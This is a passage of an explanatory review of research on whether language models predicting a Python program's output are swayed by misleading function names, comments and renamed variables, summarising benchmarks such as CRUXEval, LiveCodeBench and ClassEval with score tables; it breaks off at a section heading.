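# Do language models trust what code says over what it does?

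## What does it mean for code to say one thing and do another?

Source code is the text programmers write to give a computer instructions. People also read it to find out what the instructions are for and whether they are right. Language models, AI systems that learn to predict text from very large amounts of it, increasingly do the same. Much of the text is there only for these readers. Programmers name the parts of a program and add explanatory comments, and the wording they choose usually doesn't affect the program's results. The wording usually agrees with the instructions, but programming languages don't require this. When the two disagree, a reader who wants to know what the program will do has to decide which to rely on.

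The Python function below builds on an example from *When Names Disappear* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025), in which a routine named `compute_max` adds up numbers.

```python
def compute_max(values):
    """Return the largest number in the list."""
    result = 0
    for v in values:
        result = result + v   # keep the larger value
    return result
```

A reader who relies on the names would expect compute_max([3, 9, 4]) to return 9, the largest number in the list. Someone who follows the operations instead starts with result at 0, adds 3, 9 and 4, and gets 16, which is what Python returns. Both remarks in the function support the wrong answer, and neither affects what Python returns.

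An *identifier* is a name the programmer chose for a variable, function or class. The identifiers here are compute_max, values, result and v. A *comment* is a note for human readers, which in Python runs from # to the end of the line. The text in triple quotation marks is a *docstring*. It comes at the start of a function, describes what the function should do, and does not affect the result. *Execution semantics* means what a program does when run, which depends on its operations and not on the wording of its names or comments. *Output prediction* is the task of stating what a program returns for a given input without running it. CRUXEval, a 2024 benchmark of 800 short Python functions, tests language models on this task.

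*A Theory of Dual Channel Constraints* (Casalnuovo, Barr and colleagues, 2020) describes code as having two channels, an algorithmic one for the machine and a natural-language one for people. The natural-language channel takes up most of the text, since identifiers account for almost 70% of the characters in source code (Allamanis, Barr and colleagues, 2017, *A Survey of Machine Learning for Big Code and Naturalness*).

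### What renaming leaves alone

A *meaning-preserving change* is an edit that leaves the program's behaviour the same. Consistent renaming is the standard example. Here is the same function with new names and without its remarks:

```python
def func0(var0):
    var1 = 0
    for var2 in var0:
        var1 = var1 + var2
    return var1
```

A *placeholder name*, such as `var1`, has no descriptive content. A *misleading name*, such as `compute_max`, suggests behaviour that the code does not have. The new version still returns 16 because a name inside a program is a label that links the places that refer to the same thing. Here, one label links the total that is set to 0 before the loop, added to inside it and returned after it. Any label works, provided that every occurrence changes together and no two things end up sharing one. If someone renamed `v` in the original to `result`, the loop would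 overwrite the running total with each number in turn and double it, and the function would return 8.

Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), whose Face/Off framework tests models on renamed code, check automatically that renaming changes only the identifiers. They parse the program before and after renaming into syntax trees, which record its grammatical structure, and compare the trees.

Changing a name sometimes changes what a program does. Some programs look names up while they run. Python's getattr function takes an attribute's name as text, so getattr(account, "balance") fails if a programmer renames balance in the account's class but not in the text. Other names refer to functions or variables defined in a different file. Changing the word sorted in a call to Python's built-in sorting function makes Python look for a different function, which may not exist. Shen and colleagues leave both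 kinds of name out of their standard test.

External names are also a special case because they may be the only evidence of what a call does, as when a snippet calls normalise_address but the definition is elsewhere. A reader who relies on the name is then making the best guess available, even though the question is about behaviour.

### Why names are usually worth believing

The idea that code resembles ordinary language in its regularity goes back to Hindle, Barr and colleagues (2012), in *On the Naturalness of Software*. They conjectured that real programs, whatever a programming language allows in theory, are mostly simple and repetitive, and therefore predictable. To test this they trained n-gram models, which predict each token (a name, number or symbol) from the few tokens before it, on ten Java projects and on English text. They then measured cross-entropy, the average surprise per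 token:

H = −(1/n) · Σ log₂ p(aᵢ | a₁ … aᵢ₋₁)

Here a₁ to aₙ are the tokens of a text the model has not seen, and p is the probability the model gave to each. As the models took in more context, surprise fell to just under 8 bits for English and, in some cases, to under 2 bits for Java. Eight bits correspond to a choice among 256 equally likely tokens, and two bits to a choice among four. Java's strict grammar does not explain all of its predictability, since a model trained on one project predicted that project better than it predicted the other nine.

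Allamanis and colleagues later stated the *naturalness hypothesis* in general form: software is a form of human communication, large collections of it have statistical properties like those of natural language, and developers can use these properties to build better programming tools. Hindle and colleagues, though, measured repetition in code with the comments removed. They did not test whether a function's name fits what the function does, which is the regularity that matters for compute_max.

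*Debugging Method Names* (Høst and Østvold, 2009) provides more direct evidence. It compared names with bodies for about 1.09 million Java methods (functions that belong to a class) from 100 applications and libraries. For each common naming pattern, such as names that begin with "contains", a program derived rules about which features the bodies almost always had or almost always lacked, such as a true-or-false return value, a loop, or a change to stored data. A method that broke a rule for its name counted as having a naming bug. In most applications, roughly 1 to 2% of the methods that the rules covered had one. For example, containsField in the AspectJ project returns the field itself, although its name suggests a yes-or-no answer.

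That percentage is rough. Rules existed only where deviation was rare, and they came from much the same code that Høst and Østvold then checked, so the method partly explains the low rate, although a few applications from outside the collection had similar rates. The features are also too coarse to record which arithmetic a method performs, so the check could miss a method that adds where its name suggests multiplying. Still, the result suggests that Java programmers mostly use the same verbs for the same kinds of work.

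The exceptions are sometimes blatant. Arnaoudova (2014), in *Towards Improving the Code Lexicon and its Consistency*, catalogued 17 types of mismatch from three open-source Java projects. Some methods do more than their names suggest, some do less, and some do the opposite. In Eclipse, a widely used programming environment, a method named isClassPathCorrect returns nothing. The comment on a getChildren method describes an empty result for objects without children, but the method returns an empty result for every object. Another method, isNavigateForwardEnabled, has a comment about navigating back.

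If mismatches are this uncommon, a model that learns from real code gains by using names, and so do people. Casalnuovo and colleagues point out that reading the name quicksort on a correctly named function is much easier than stepping through the algorithm. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one name in fifty is false and that a reader who traces the operations makes a mistake one time in ten, independently of the name. When the name and the trace disagree, the name is right about five times in six, so a reader with no time to repeat the trace should believe the name. The same policy fails every time on a test whose author has made all the names false.

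So using names is not an error in itself. Shen and colleagues reserve the term "lexical overemphasis" for disproportionate sensitivity to names while the relevant structure of the program stays the same. They ask whether a model's dependence on names stays calibrated when the names are missing or conflict with the code. The few lines of compute_max contain all the evidence needed to answer the question, so a model that answers 9 has given weight to a hint when it could have worked out the answer.

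### Lost cues, distraction and steering

Suppose a model correctly predicts the output of a summing function when the function is named compute_sum, but not when it is named compute_max. The model may have relied on the false name, but the drop in accuracy could have other causes.

One possibility is that the model lost a useful cue. The name compute_sum helps a reader who is unsure about the loop, and any other name removes that help. Placeholder names test for this. If accuracy falls when the function is renamed func0, the model was using the original name. Its wrong answers should then vary. It might answer 12 after stopping a step early or 17 after a slip in the addition, but 9 should not be especially common.

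Distraction, by contrast, occurs when strange or irrelevant text disrupts the model's work without suggesting anything about the result. Le and colleagues built two sets of names that can test for this, one of long strings of look-alike characters and one of terms from unrelated fields, such as adrenaline_fd. Lower accuracy with these names than with placeholder names, again with scattered errors, would point to distraction. An irrelevant comment can also test for it. The comparison is imperfect because placeholders such as func0 and var1 are themselves unusual in well-kept code, so some of the accuracy lost with them may come from their unfamiliarity.

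With steering, the model treats the false text as information about behaviour, and its answer moves toward what the text describes. This can be detected from the content of its errors. Suppose the code sums a list but its names describe finding the maximum. Given [3, 9, 4], a steered model answers 9 more often than it does when the names are placeholders. The comparison with placeholders is needed because a model can pick the largest number in a list for other reasons. The input must also give different results for the two operations. The list [9] doesn't, since its sum and maximum are the same. Written summaries have no single right answer, so Shen and colleagues take the false names from a second program and check whether the model's summary resembles the description of that program more than a description chosen at random.

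These effects can occur together and offset one another. *Combining Static Code Analysis and Large Language Models Improves Correctness and Performance* (2026) describes a test in which models had to recognise implementations of known algorithms, first with the original identifiers and then with random ones. Random names can raise precision, the share of a model's reported matches that are correct. One possible explanation in the paper is that a method named "sort" that does not implement bubble sort can no longer cause a false match. Because renaming removes misleading hints as well as useful ones, an experiment that finds little overall change after renaming does not show that the model ignored the names.

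### Behaviour and intent

How much a model should be faulted for relying on names also depends on the task. When the task is to predict the output of a self-contained function, the operations completely determine the answer. Summarising is at least partly about what the code is for, and the operations may not contain that information.

Le and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, a Python class that implements the game Minesweeper. When the class used names such as MinesweeperGame, sweep and check_won, the model identified the game and described its winning conditions. After the researchers replaced the names, the model described updates to a grid and increments to neighbouring cells, line by line, and did not mention a game. The second summary is poor but not false, because the program does update a grid. Most of the evidence that the grid was meant as a game was in the names.

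Sometimes the structure of code is enough to reveal its purpose. Le and colleagues also tested GPT-4o on solutions to programming-contest problems, such as a short function that turns a string into a palindrome. Without the original names, its score for summarising these solutions fell only from 73.4 to 70.1 on a 100-point scale, while its score for summarising whole classes fell from 87.3 to 58.7. GPT-4o also graded the summaries. Contest programmers tend to use names of one or two letters, so there was little to remove.

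A worse summary after renaming is therefore weak evidence of a fault, because the task may have needed the information in the original names. To control for this, Shen and colleagues picked 317 Python variables whose type (number, text, list and so on) is already clear from the surrounding code, and asked three older models, GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B, to state the type. Giving the variable a placeholder or misleading name changed accuracy by only −3.2 to +2.2 percentage points. Many of these questions were easy, with scores near the maximum before renaming, so the control does not show that models ignore names whenever the code is sufficient. It does suggest that the larger drops on tasks like summarising come partly from losing information those tasks ordinarily use.

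A bug is a gap between what code does and what its author intended, so looking for bugs involves both. Høst and Østvold note that when a function's name conflicts with its body, the conflict can be fixed by changing either one. In compute_max, the name, docstring and comment all suggest that the author wanted the maximum, so the addition is probably the mistake. A reviewer who ignored the wording would see a function that correctly adds up a list and would find no bug.

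## How well can language models predict what a program will do?

A model that answers 9 for `compute_max([3, 9, 4])` may have relied on the function's name, but it may also be bad at following loops. To tell which, we need to know how well models predict outputs when nothing in the code is false. In early 2024, the best model got more than a third of a set of very short functions wrong when it answered without writing out its reasoning. By late 2025, two models scored almost perfectly on the same functions, but one did much worse when researchers changed the inputs.

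### CRUXEval and its first scores

Gu, Rozière and colleagues (2024) built the *CRUXEval* benchmark from programs that a language model wrote. They gave Code Llama 34B, a Meta model from 2023, the name of one of 69 built-in Python operations on strings, lists and dictionaries (tables that pair keys with values). The model then wrote a function that used the operation, along with five test inputs. The researchers collected about 102,000 functions this way and ran them on these inputs to get the correct outputs.

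The researchers then discarded functions that needed hard arithmetic or a lot of memory. The remaining functions had 75 to 300 characters, used no decimal numbers, behaved the same way on every run and did not crash on their inputs. Gu and colleagues judged that a good programmer could work out each answer in a minute or so. They drew 800 functions at random and kept one input for each. In the output task, a model completes a statement of the form f(input) == ??, and an automatic check runs the function to see whether the statement is true. In a companion task, the model sees the output and must give any input that produces it.

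This is one of the items, slightly tidied by Gu and colleagues for readability:

```python
def f(string):
    string_x = string.rstrip("a")
    string = string_x.rstrip("e")
    return string
```

The input is "xxxxaaee". Python's rstrip("a") removes every a from the end of a string, stopping at the first other character. This string ends in e, so the first operation removes nothing. The second removes both e's, and the function returns "xxxxaa". GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, answered "xxxx", which would be correct if the two operations came in the opposite order.

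GPT-4 got 63% of the output items right by *direct answering*, which means answering without writing out intermediate steps. The best openly available models got 44%. GPT-4 reached about 82% with a *chain of thought*, which means writing out intermediate steps before the answer. Being good at writing code did not guarantee a good score. Code Llama 34B solved 53.7% of HumanEval, a set of short code-writing tasks. WizardCoder 34B, a version of that model with further training, solved 73.2% but was not significantly better on CRUXEval.

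Those scores are now out of date. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (Spiess, Devanbu and Barr, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, both from late 2025, on the 800 items with the original prompt. Each got 99.2% right, which leaves too few errors to tell strong models apart. The figure depends on the set-up, though. A later version of *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?* (Orvalho and Kwiatkowska, 2025) used a different prompt and a five-minute limit, and reported only 86.0% for GPT-5.2 and 76.8% for Gemini 3. The reason for the difference is unclear.

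Even a score of 99% on CRUXEval is little evidence that a model can resist false names. Every function in the benchmark is named `f`, so a model never has to choose between a descriptive function name and the operations. The variables do have ordinary names, and one of them may have caused a mistake by GPT-4. In that problem, the function takes two arguments, `prefix` and `s`, and returns `str.removeprefix(prefix, s)`. Despite the names, Python treats the first argument as the text to edit and the second as the prefix to remove. Given 'hymi' and 'hymifulhxhzpnyihyf', the function finds nothing to remove and returns 'hymi'. Even with a chain of thought, GPT-4 answered 'fulhxhzpnyihyf', which is what remains after removing `prefix` from `s`.

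Gu and colleagues suggest that the name may have misled the model, and the wrong answer is consistent with that. But they did not test the item with placeholder names, and the unusual form of the call could also have caused the mistake. Python programmers normally put the text to edit in front of `removeprefix`.

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) is a harder test that applies CRUXEval's output task to solutions of programming contest problems. Names in these solutions can help a model predict the output. For example, one LeetCode solution, which finds the smallest possible sum of a set of numbers under certain conditions, is named minPossibleSum. A model that reads this name and knows the problem could predict the output correctly without following the operations.

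Jain and colleagues also recorded when each problem came out, because a model may have seen older problems and their solutions in training. In LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o did markedly worse on LeetCode problems published after its training data ended, both at writing code and at predicting outputs from a problem description. CRUXEval doesn't allow this comparison, and all its items and answers have been public since January 2024.

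### New inputs for the same programs

Another way to check a near-perfect score is to keep the programs and change their inputs. Spiess and colleagues wrote software that altered each CRUXEval input without changing its type, so a list of numbers stayed a list of numbers. They then ran the programs on the new inputs to get the new outputs. For 684 of the 800 programs, this produced ten different inputs on which the program ran without an error, and the researchers tested 14 models on these cases.

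GPT-5.2 got 99.1% of the original inputs for these programs right but only 79.6% of the new ones. Gemini 3 Pro got 99% of both right. GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model from August 2025, went from 96.8% to 96.6%. The other eleven models were much smaller and far less accurate than the frontier models, but none lost more than three percentage points.

The new inputs were probably not harder in general, because the other models did about as well on them as on the original ones. GPT-5.2 may have learned the published answers in training. Its score on the original inputs also fell to about 76% when Spiess and colleagues renamed the variables or reworded the prompt, as one would expect if it partly recalled familiar items. The researchers used the default settings for all three commercial models, so the models may have differed in how much they reasoned before answering. That could help explain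 why GPT-5.2 did worse than Gemini 3 Pro on the new inputs, but not why GPT-5.2 did so much better on the original inputs than on the new ones at the same settings.

An average over all inputs cannot show whether a model makes occasional mistakes everywhere or fails repeatedly on certain programs. For this Spiess and colleagues introduced *program-level strict robustness* (PSR), the share of programs for which a model gets every new input right:

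PSR = (1/|P|) · Σₚ Πᵢ c(p, i)

Here |P| is the number of programs, and c(p, i) is 1 if the model correctly predicts the output of program p on input i and 0 otherwise. The product over the ten inputs is 1 only when all ten predictions are right. Gemini 3 Pro scored 97%, GPT-5 Nano 83% and GPT-5.2 56%.

GPT-5.2's mistakes cluster in certain programs. If each prediction were right with probability 0.796, independently of the others, GPT-5.2 would get all ten right for about 10% of programs (0.796¹⁰), but it did so for 56%. The published percentages imply roughly 1,395 wrong answers, all in about 300 programs, with an average of between four and five wrong answers out of ten in each. GPT-5.2 made no mistakes on the other 384 programs.

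Some clustering is normal, because some programs are harder than others. But GPT-5.2 did oddly well on the original inputs of the programs it later failed. It missed only about six original inputs in the whole set, so for at least 294 of the 300 programs it gave the correct published answer and then got at least one similar input wrong. A single correct prediction was therefore a poor guide to whether GPT-5.2 could follow the program.

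### Inputs that make a program crash

CRUXEval leaves out inputs that cause an *exception*, an error that stops a Python program unless the program handles it. Spiess and colleagues collected 834 such inputs while making their new inputs. With the original CRUXEval prompt, GPT-5 Nano correctly identified the particular error 72% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 49% and GPT-5.2 only 15%.

The prompt partly caused these failures. It asks the model to complete the statement with a plain value and does not mention exceptions, so a model that follows it literally has to invent an output for a program that has none. When Spiess and colleagues added an instruction to report any exception and one worked example, the scores rose to 88% for GPT-5 Nano, 98% for Gemini 3 Pro and 81% for GPT-5.2. At least the two larger models could therefore follow the code in most of the cases they had originally failed.

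The missing instruction is only part of the explanation, because accuracy under the original prompt varied widely with the kind of error. GPT-5.2 correctly predicted 83% of the errors that occur when a program looks up a key that is missing from a dictionary, but only 5% of type errors, which occur when an operation receives the wrong kind of value, such as when a program adds a number to text. Type errors were also hard for the other two models. An instruction to track the type of every variable, with no mention of exceptions, raised Gemini 3 Pro to 82% overall but left GPT-5.2 at 16%.

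### Longer runs and intermediate values

CRUXEval's functions are short, and most need only a few steps. Spiess and colleagues counted the decisions in each run, such as whether to repeat a loop or which branch to take. Across their 14 models, accuracy was 59% for runs with at most one decision and 34% for runs with more than 27. Most of these models were small. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy did not fall as the number of decisions rose.

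*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (Chen, Bucur and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a more demanding set of 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs, mostly difficult contest solutions. Each case has four tasks. In two of them, the model predicts the program's final output, once for an input that produces a short run and once for one that produces a longer run. In the other two, it gives the values of chosen variables during the longer run, first partway through a loop and then just after the loop ends. The models had no tools, so they could not run code.

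One of the contest programs reads a string of 0s and 1s from left to right, updating two counters and a running total. The short input, 00110, takes five passes through the loop and gives 9. The long input, 01 repeated 501 times, takes 1,002 passes and gives 251,502. A formula gives the same total without working through every pass. The first 0 adds nothing, the next adds 2, the next 4 and so on, while every 1 adds 2, so the total is 501 × 500 + 2 × 501. Chen and colleagues point out that models may find such formulas or recognise a known algorithm, so a correct output does not show that a model simulated the run.

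They tested four models from 2026, three of them at two reasoning settings. All four can act as *reasoning models*, which are trained to produce a long chain of thought before answering. "High" means the researchers requested a lot of this reasoning. "Off" means none, except for GPT-5.6 Sol, where it means the minimum OpenAI offers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with missing responses counted as wrong.

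| Model and reasoning setting | Output, short run | Output, long run | Values inside the loop | Values after the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 |
| GLM-5.3, high | 87.2 | 64.5 | 36.2 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3.8 27B, high | 82.0 | 44.2 | 16.5 | 14.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, off | 46.2 | 32.5 | 7.5 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, off | 19.2 | 14.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
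| Qwen3.8 27B, off | 12.2 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Reasoning made the largest difference. With it turned down, GPT-5.6 Sol got fewer than half of the short runs right, and the other two models tested this way got fewer than a fifth. If an experiment on false names uses direct answering, the models will therefore often be unable to follow difficult programs, and a false name could influence their answers more.

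It is unclear whether length itself causes the lower scores on long runs. In 2,397 paired comparisons on Python programs, switching to the long input turned 528 right answers into wrong ones and 147 wrong answers into right ones. But the long inputs also led to different branches, larger numbers and longer answers. After Chen and colleagues adjusted for the task, the source of the programs and the model setting, each doubling in run length multiplied the odds of an error by about 1.05 (95% interval 0.99 to 1.11), which is compatible with length itself having no effect.

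The questions about intermediate values also differ from the output questions in several ways. The model sees a modified program, must answer in a structured format and often must get several values right at once. In the contest program above, the final output is just the total, but the question about the end of the loop requires the total and two other values.

Every model failed almost all of the tasks that used one routine from NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks, with 30 different inputs. GPT-5.6 Sol at high reasoning got 6 of the 120 tasks right, and the other six settings got none. One routine cannot represent library code in general, but the result shows that accuracy on contest programs can differ greatly from accuracy on other real code.

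Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Codoku* that a coding agent, a model with tools for running programs, can solve tasks like CRUXEval's without understanding the program or predicting what it will do. In a few tool calls, the agent can run f on the input and copy the result, even if the names in the code are misleading. The researchers consider such benchmarks still valuable for models without tools, but no longer suitable for agents.

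Li and colleagues therefore designed puzzles around incomplete programs, which cannot run until someone fills in the blanks. The finished program must return a given result by following a prescribed path through the code. Even a toy example with eight blanks has 16,200 possible fillings, of which six work. The programs come from an automatic generator and have no practical purpose, so a descriptive name could reveal little.

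Agents built on five recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had up to an hour and $15 for each puzzle. They could run their attempts and use an automatic checker. They solved 39% to 77% of the small puzzles, depending on the model, and the best agent solved 54% of the large ones. These scores reflect skill at searching for a solution as well as following code, so they can't be compared with accuracy on output prediction.

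### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A benchmark that checks only outputs can mark a model correct even when it has misread the code. For example, a model that relies on the name `compute_max` instead of the function's code still gives the right output for the list [9]. Two groups have tried to measure how often models predict the right output despite misreading the code, though neither looked specifically for mistakes caused by names.

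For *CoRE*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) collected several working solutions, all written by language models, to each of 60 programming problems. To pass a problem, a model had to predict the right output for every solution on every test input. The researchers also wrote 243 questions about values partway through a run, such as the value of a total when a loop stops early. GPT-5, from August 2025, passed 84.6% of the problems when prompted for a direct answer but got only 19.0% of the intermediate questions right. When prompted for a chain of thought, it scored 87.9% and 64.9%. Gao and colleagues call it "superficial execution" when a model gives the correct output without working out the correct steps.

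The evidence for that reading is weaker than the gap suggests. The researchers asked about intermediate values separately, so a wrong answer there doesn't show how the model predicted the output. Results from the other models also make the explanation doubtful. Claude 3.7, an older Anthropic model, passed only 12.1% of the problems with the direct prompt but answered 61.9% of the intermediate questions correctly. It would be strange if a model so much worse than GPT-5 at predicting outputs were three times as good at tracing the steps. GPT-5's low score on the intermediate questions may have more to do with how it responded to that prompt. The published percentages also don't match the 60 problems that Gao and colleagues describe, but fit a set of 91.

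*CoRE* provides better evidence that the way code is written affects predictions even when its behaviour stays the same. With the direct prompt, Claude 3.7 got 67.2% of individual predictions right on average, but it rarely got every version of a problem right. Models tended to do best on solutions written by models from their own company. The solutions differed in both structure and names, so the results do not isolate the effect of names.

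To examine the reasoning behind predictions, Orvalho and Kwiatkowska asked nine models to predict the outputs of LiveCodeBench programs and explain their answers. Seven of the models were told when an answer was wrong and could try again a limited number of times. Experts who did not know which model had written an explanation then judged whether each explanation that led to a correct prediction described the run accurately. Each explanation was labelled three times separately, and disagreements were resolved through discussion.

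Flawed explanations were common for most of the small models but rare for the strongest models on LiveCodeBench. They accompanied 55% of the correct predictions by Llama 3.2, a Meta model with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and 50% of those by Mistral 7B. The rate was 10% for Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, 3% for the larger Qwen3-Coder 30B, and only 0.2% for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. Those last two models came out after the benchmark and may have been trained on it, so their explanations might be less reliable on new programs. A written explanation may also leave out what actually produced the answer.

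The minPossibleSum function provides an example of such a flaw. It starts with a set that contains the number 1 and adds numbers while the set has fewer than n members. When n is 1, the set is already full, so the loop never runs and the function returns 1. Qwen2.5-Coder wrote that the loop would run once because n was 1, added 2 to the set and answered 3. When told that this was wrong, it corrected its reasoning and its answer. SemCoder, another small model trained for code, was right the first time. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska then renamed one variable from `arr` to `eAJMfVcq`, and both models got the answer wrong.

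## Do predictions get worse when names are removed or false?

Predictions usually get worse when names are removed or false. Researchers were already lowering code models' scores by renaming variables before ChatGPT appeared, and renaming still makes most recent models somewhat less accurate at predicting a program's output. The reason is less clear. In the most detailed output-prediction experiment so far, false names did less harm on average than meaningless ones. We would expect the opposite if models simply believed names.

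### The early renaming studies

The code models of 2019 to 2023 were small by today's standards, and most could not explain a program or trace it in words. They turned code into a list of numbers, and researchers then trained them further for one task, such as searching a code library. Le and colleagues cite two studies that found such models brittle. Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code*, changed models' answers by editing the code, including by giving variables new, natural-looking names. Gao, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, found substantial drops in performance after simple renaming.

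In *How Does Naming Affect LLMs on Code Analysis Tasks?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) looked at which names matter, using GraphCodeBERT, a 2021 model that also learns how values pass between variables. They replaced the variable names, the names in function definitions, the names in function calls, or all three. The new names were either random strings, such as oe4yqk4cit2maq7t, or real names shuffled around the code, so that bubble_sort might become aes_encryption.

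In one task, the model had to find the function that matched a written description among 999 others. The score is 1 divided by the position of the right function in the model's ranking, averaged over all descriptions, so 100% means that the right function always came first. Replacing all the names with random strings lowered the score from 70.4% to 17.4% for Java and from 68.2% to 24.1% for Python. Replacing only one kind of name lowered it far less. In Java, the drop was 2.6 points for variable names, 0.5 for names in calls and 9.5 for names in definitions. These drops total 12.6 points, compared with 53 when all the names were replaced, so the model could evidently use whatever names were left.

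A large drop is unsurprising here, because the task is to match English to code and most of the English in code is in its names. The other task, deciding whether two Java functions do the same thing, was more about what code does. The model's F1 score, which penalises both missed and false matches, fell only from 94.9% to 86.8% when random strings replaced the names and to 84.8% when the names were shuffled.

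Wang and colleagues provide only thin evidence that false names mislead models. They suggest that shuffled names can mislead a model, since these led to slightly lower scores on average than random strings. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) cites the study as evidence that false names actively misdirect models. But when all names changed, the gap between shuffled and random names was 2 points for matching functions and only 0.4 for searching. Wang and colleagues also trained a separate model on most of each renamed dataset and tested it on the remaining fifth, so a model trained on shuffled names can learn that names in that dataset are worthless. The experiment therefore mostly measures how much useful information names carry, and is a poor test of whether a model trained on ordinary code will be misled by a false one.

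### Four ways to rename a program

Later experiments asked general-purpose models to predict a program's output, which the operations determine regardless of the names. Le and colleagues tested the widest range of new names. They selected programs with many branches, using 37 Python classes from ClassEval (the benchmark that includes the Minesweeper game) and 96 contest solutions from LiveCodeBench. For ClassEval, a model saw a whole class and a test that called its methods, and predicted the test's result. For LiveCodeBench, it predicted what a function returns.

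The four models were GPT-4o, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder 480B, DeepSeek V3 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, all from 2024 or 2025. None is a reasoning model, but all were prompted to work through the program step by step, so these are chain-of-thought results.

Each program appeared with its original names and in four renamed versions: with placeholders, misleading names, strings of look-alike characters, and "cross-domain" names from unrelated fields.

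With look-alike names, the summing function would look something like this:

```python
def llllIlll(llllllIl):
    lllllIll = 0
    for lllIllll in llllllIl:
        lllllIll = lllllIll + lllIllll
    return lllllIll
```

It still returns 16 for [3, 9, 4], and only the misleading version contains a hint that the answer is 9.

The table gives the percentage of correct predictions when a model has one attempt.

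| Programs | Model | Original | Placeholder | Look-alike | Cross-domain | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClassEval | GPT-4o | 76.6 | 70.2 | 74.7 | 75.1 | 71.1 |
| ClassEval | Qwen3-Coder 480B | 92.6 | 86.4 | 87.3 | 88.2 | 83.7 |
| ClassEval | DeepSeek V3 | 90.0 | 85.5 | 69.3 | 89.8 | 88.8 |
| ClassEval | Llama 4 Maverick | 81.1 | 83.4 | 72.0 | 79.9 | 80.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | GPT-4o | 82.9 | 75.5 | 68.7 | 72.1 | 82.3 |
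| LiveCodeBench | Qwen3-Coder 480B | 99.3 | 94.5 | 88.4 | 89.7 | 93.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | DeepSeek V3 | 99.3 | 98.6 | 91.8 | 98.6 | 97.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | Llama 4 Maverick | 80.2 | 65.3 | 56.4 | 63.9 | 75.5 |

Of the 32 scores on renamed programs, 31 are below the score on the original programs. The exception is Llama 4 Maverick, which did slightly better on ClassEval with placeholders. The 32 comparisons are not independent, because the four in each row share one original score. If a model did well on the original programs by chance, all four renamings would seem to hurt it. Still, scores generally fell for every model on both benchmarks, and luck is unlikely to explain all of that.

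On LiveCodeBench, 6 of the 16 comparisons show a drop of ten points or more, although Le and colleagues write that nearly all the models had double-digit drops there. Three of the six are for Llama 4 Maverick, and none of the six involves misleading names. The results in the table fall somewhere between the paper's abstract, which describes "consistent reductions" on these tasks, and its conclusion, which describes measures of behaviour as "largely invariant" apart from some exceptions.

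### Are false names worse than meaningless ones?

Le and colleagues suspect that models rely partly on memorised outputs, which familiar names help them recall. A small check with new inputs gave this some support. Such recall could explain why any renaming makes predictions worse, but not why the four renamings do so by such different amounts.

On LiveCodeBench, the four models' scores fell by an average of 14 points with look-alike names, about 9 with cross-domain names, 7 with placeholders and only 3 with misleading names. The pattern is clearest for GPT-4o, which scored 82.9% with the original names, 82.3% with misleading ones and 68.7% with look-alikes. A model that took its answers from the meaning of names should have done worst with misleading names, not with look-alikes, which have no meaning.

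Look-alike names are easy to mix up. In the function above, the running total and the current number differ only in where the capital I falls. A model that traces the loop in words has to copy these names exactly at every step, and a single slip swaps one variable for another. Placeholders remove the same useful information but are much easier to copy, so the gap in scores between the two kinds of names roughly measures this difficulty. The gap was about 7 points on LiveCodeBench and between 5 and 6 on ClassEval, although most of the ClassEval gap comes from DeepSeek V3, which fell to 69.3%.

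Misleading names, by contrast, are ordinary words and easy to tell apart. This may help a model even while their meaning misleads it, and the two effects could partly cancel. So the small drop on LiveCodeBench does not prove that the models ignored what the names meant. Settling this would require seeing the models' wrong answers, but the published scores only count right and wrong. The LiveCodeBench prompt may also have helped the models, because it asked for the code's output "even if the function is incorrect or incomplete", which is close to a warning that the function's name may not match what it does.

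The ranking is different on ClassEval. Misleading names lowered scores by 4 points on average, about as much as placeholders, and cross-domain names lowered them by only 2. Qwen3-Coder scored lowest with misleading names, 8.9 points below its original score and 2.7 below its score with placeholders, but that 2.7-point gap amounts to just one of the 37 classes. On LiveCodeBench, cross-domain names lowered scores more than placeholders did for three of the four models, which would suggest distraction, but on ClassEval they lowered scores less than placeholders did for three of the four.

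The LiveCodeBench sample is larger but still small. Every LiveCodeBench score in the table matches a whole number of right answers out of 147, which suggests 147 test cases scored once each, although Le and colleagues describe averages over five runs. If so, GPT-4o got 122 cases right with the original names, 121 with misleading names, 111 with placeholders and 101 with look-alikes. The drop of 21 with look-alikes is unlikely to be chance, but the drop of one with misleading names could easily be. For a single score near 80%, the margin of error is six or seven points either way, and more if some of the cases come from the same program. Most of the drops for misleading names are smaller than this margin.

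False names do more damage in some other tasks. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (Shen et al., 2026) tested whether four older models could complete unfinished code so that it worked. Placeholder names lowered three models' scores by 2 to 4 points and raised DeepSeek-Coder-V2's by 3. Misleading names were worse than placeholders for every model, lowering scores by between 11 points (GPT-3.5-turbo) and 29 points (DeepSeek-Coder-V2). This makes sense because a model completing code has to infer what the missing part is for, and names are evidence of that. In output prediction, the model is given the whole program, so it can also work out the answer from the code itself.

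Renaming can improve precision. In the algorithm-recognition test from *Combining Static Code Analysis and Large Language Models Improves Correctness and Performance*, three models missed more true matches when names were random, and their recall fell by 4 to 5 points. But they also reported fewer false matches, and precision rose by 5 points for a GPT model, 12 for Llama and 17 for Mixtral.

### ClassEval-Obf

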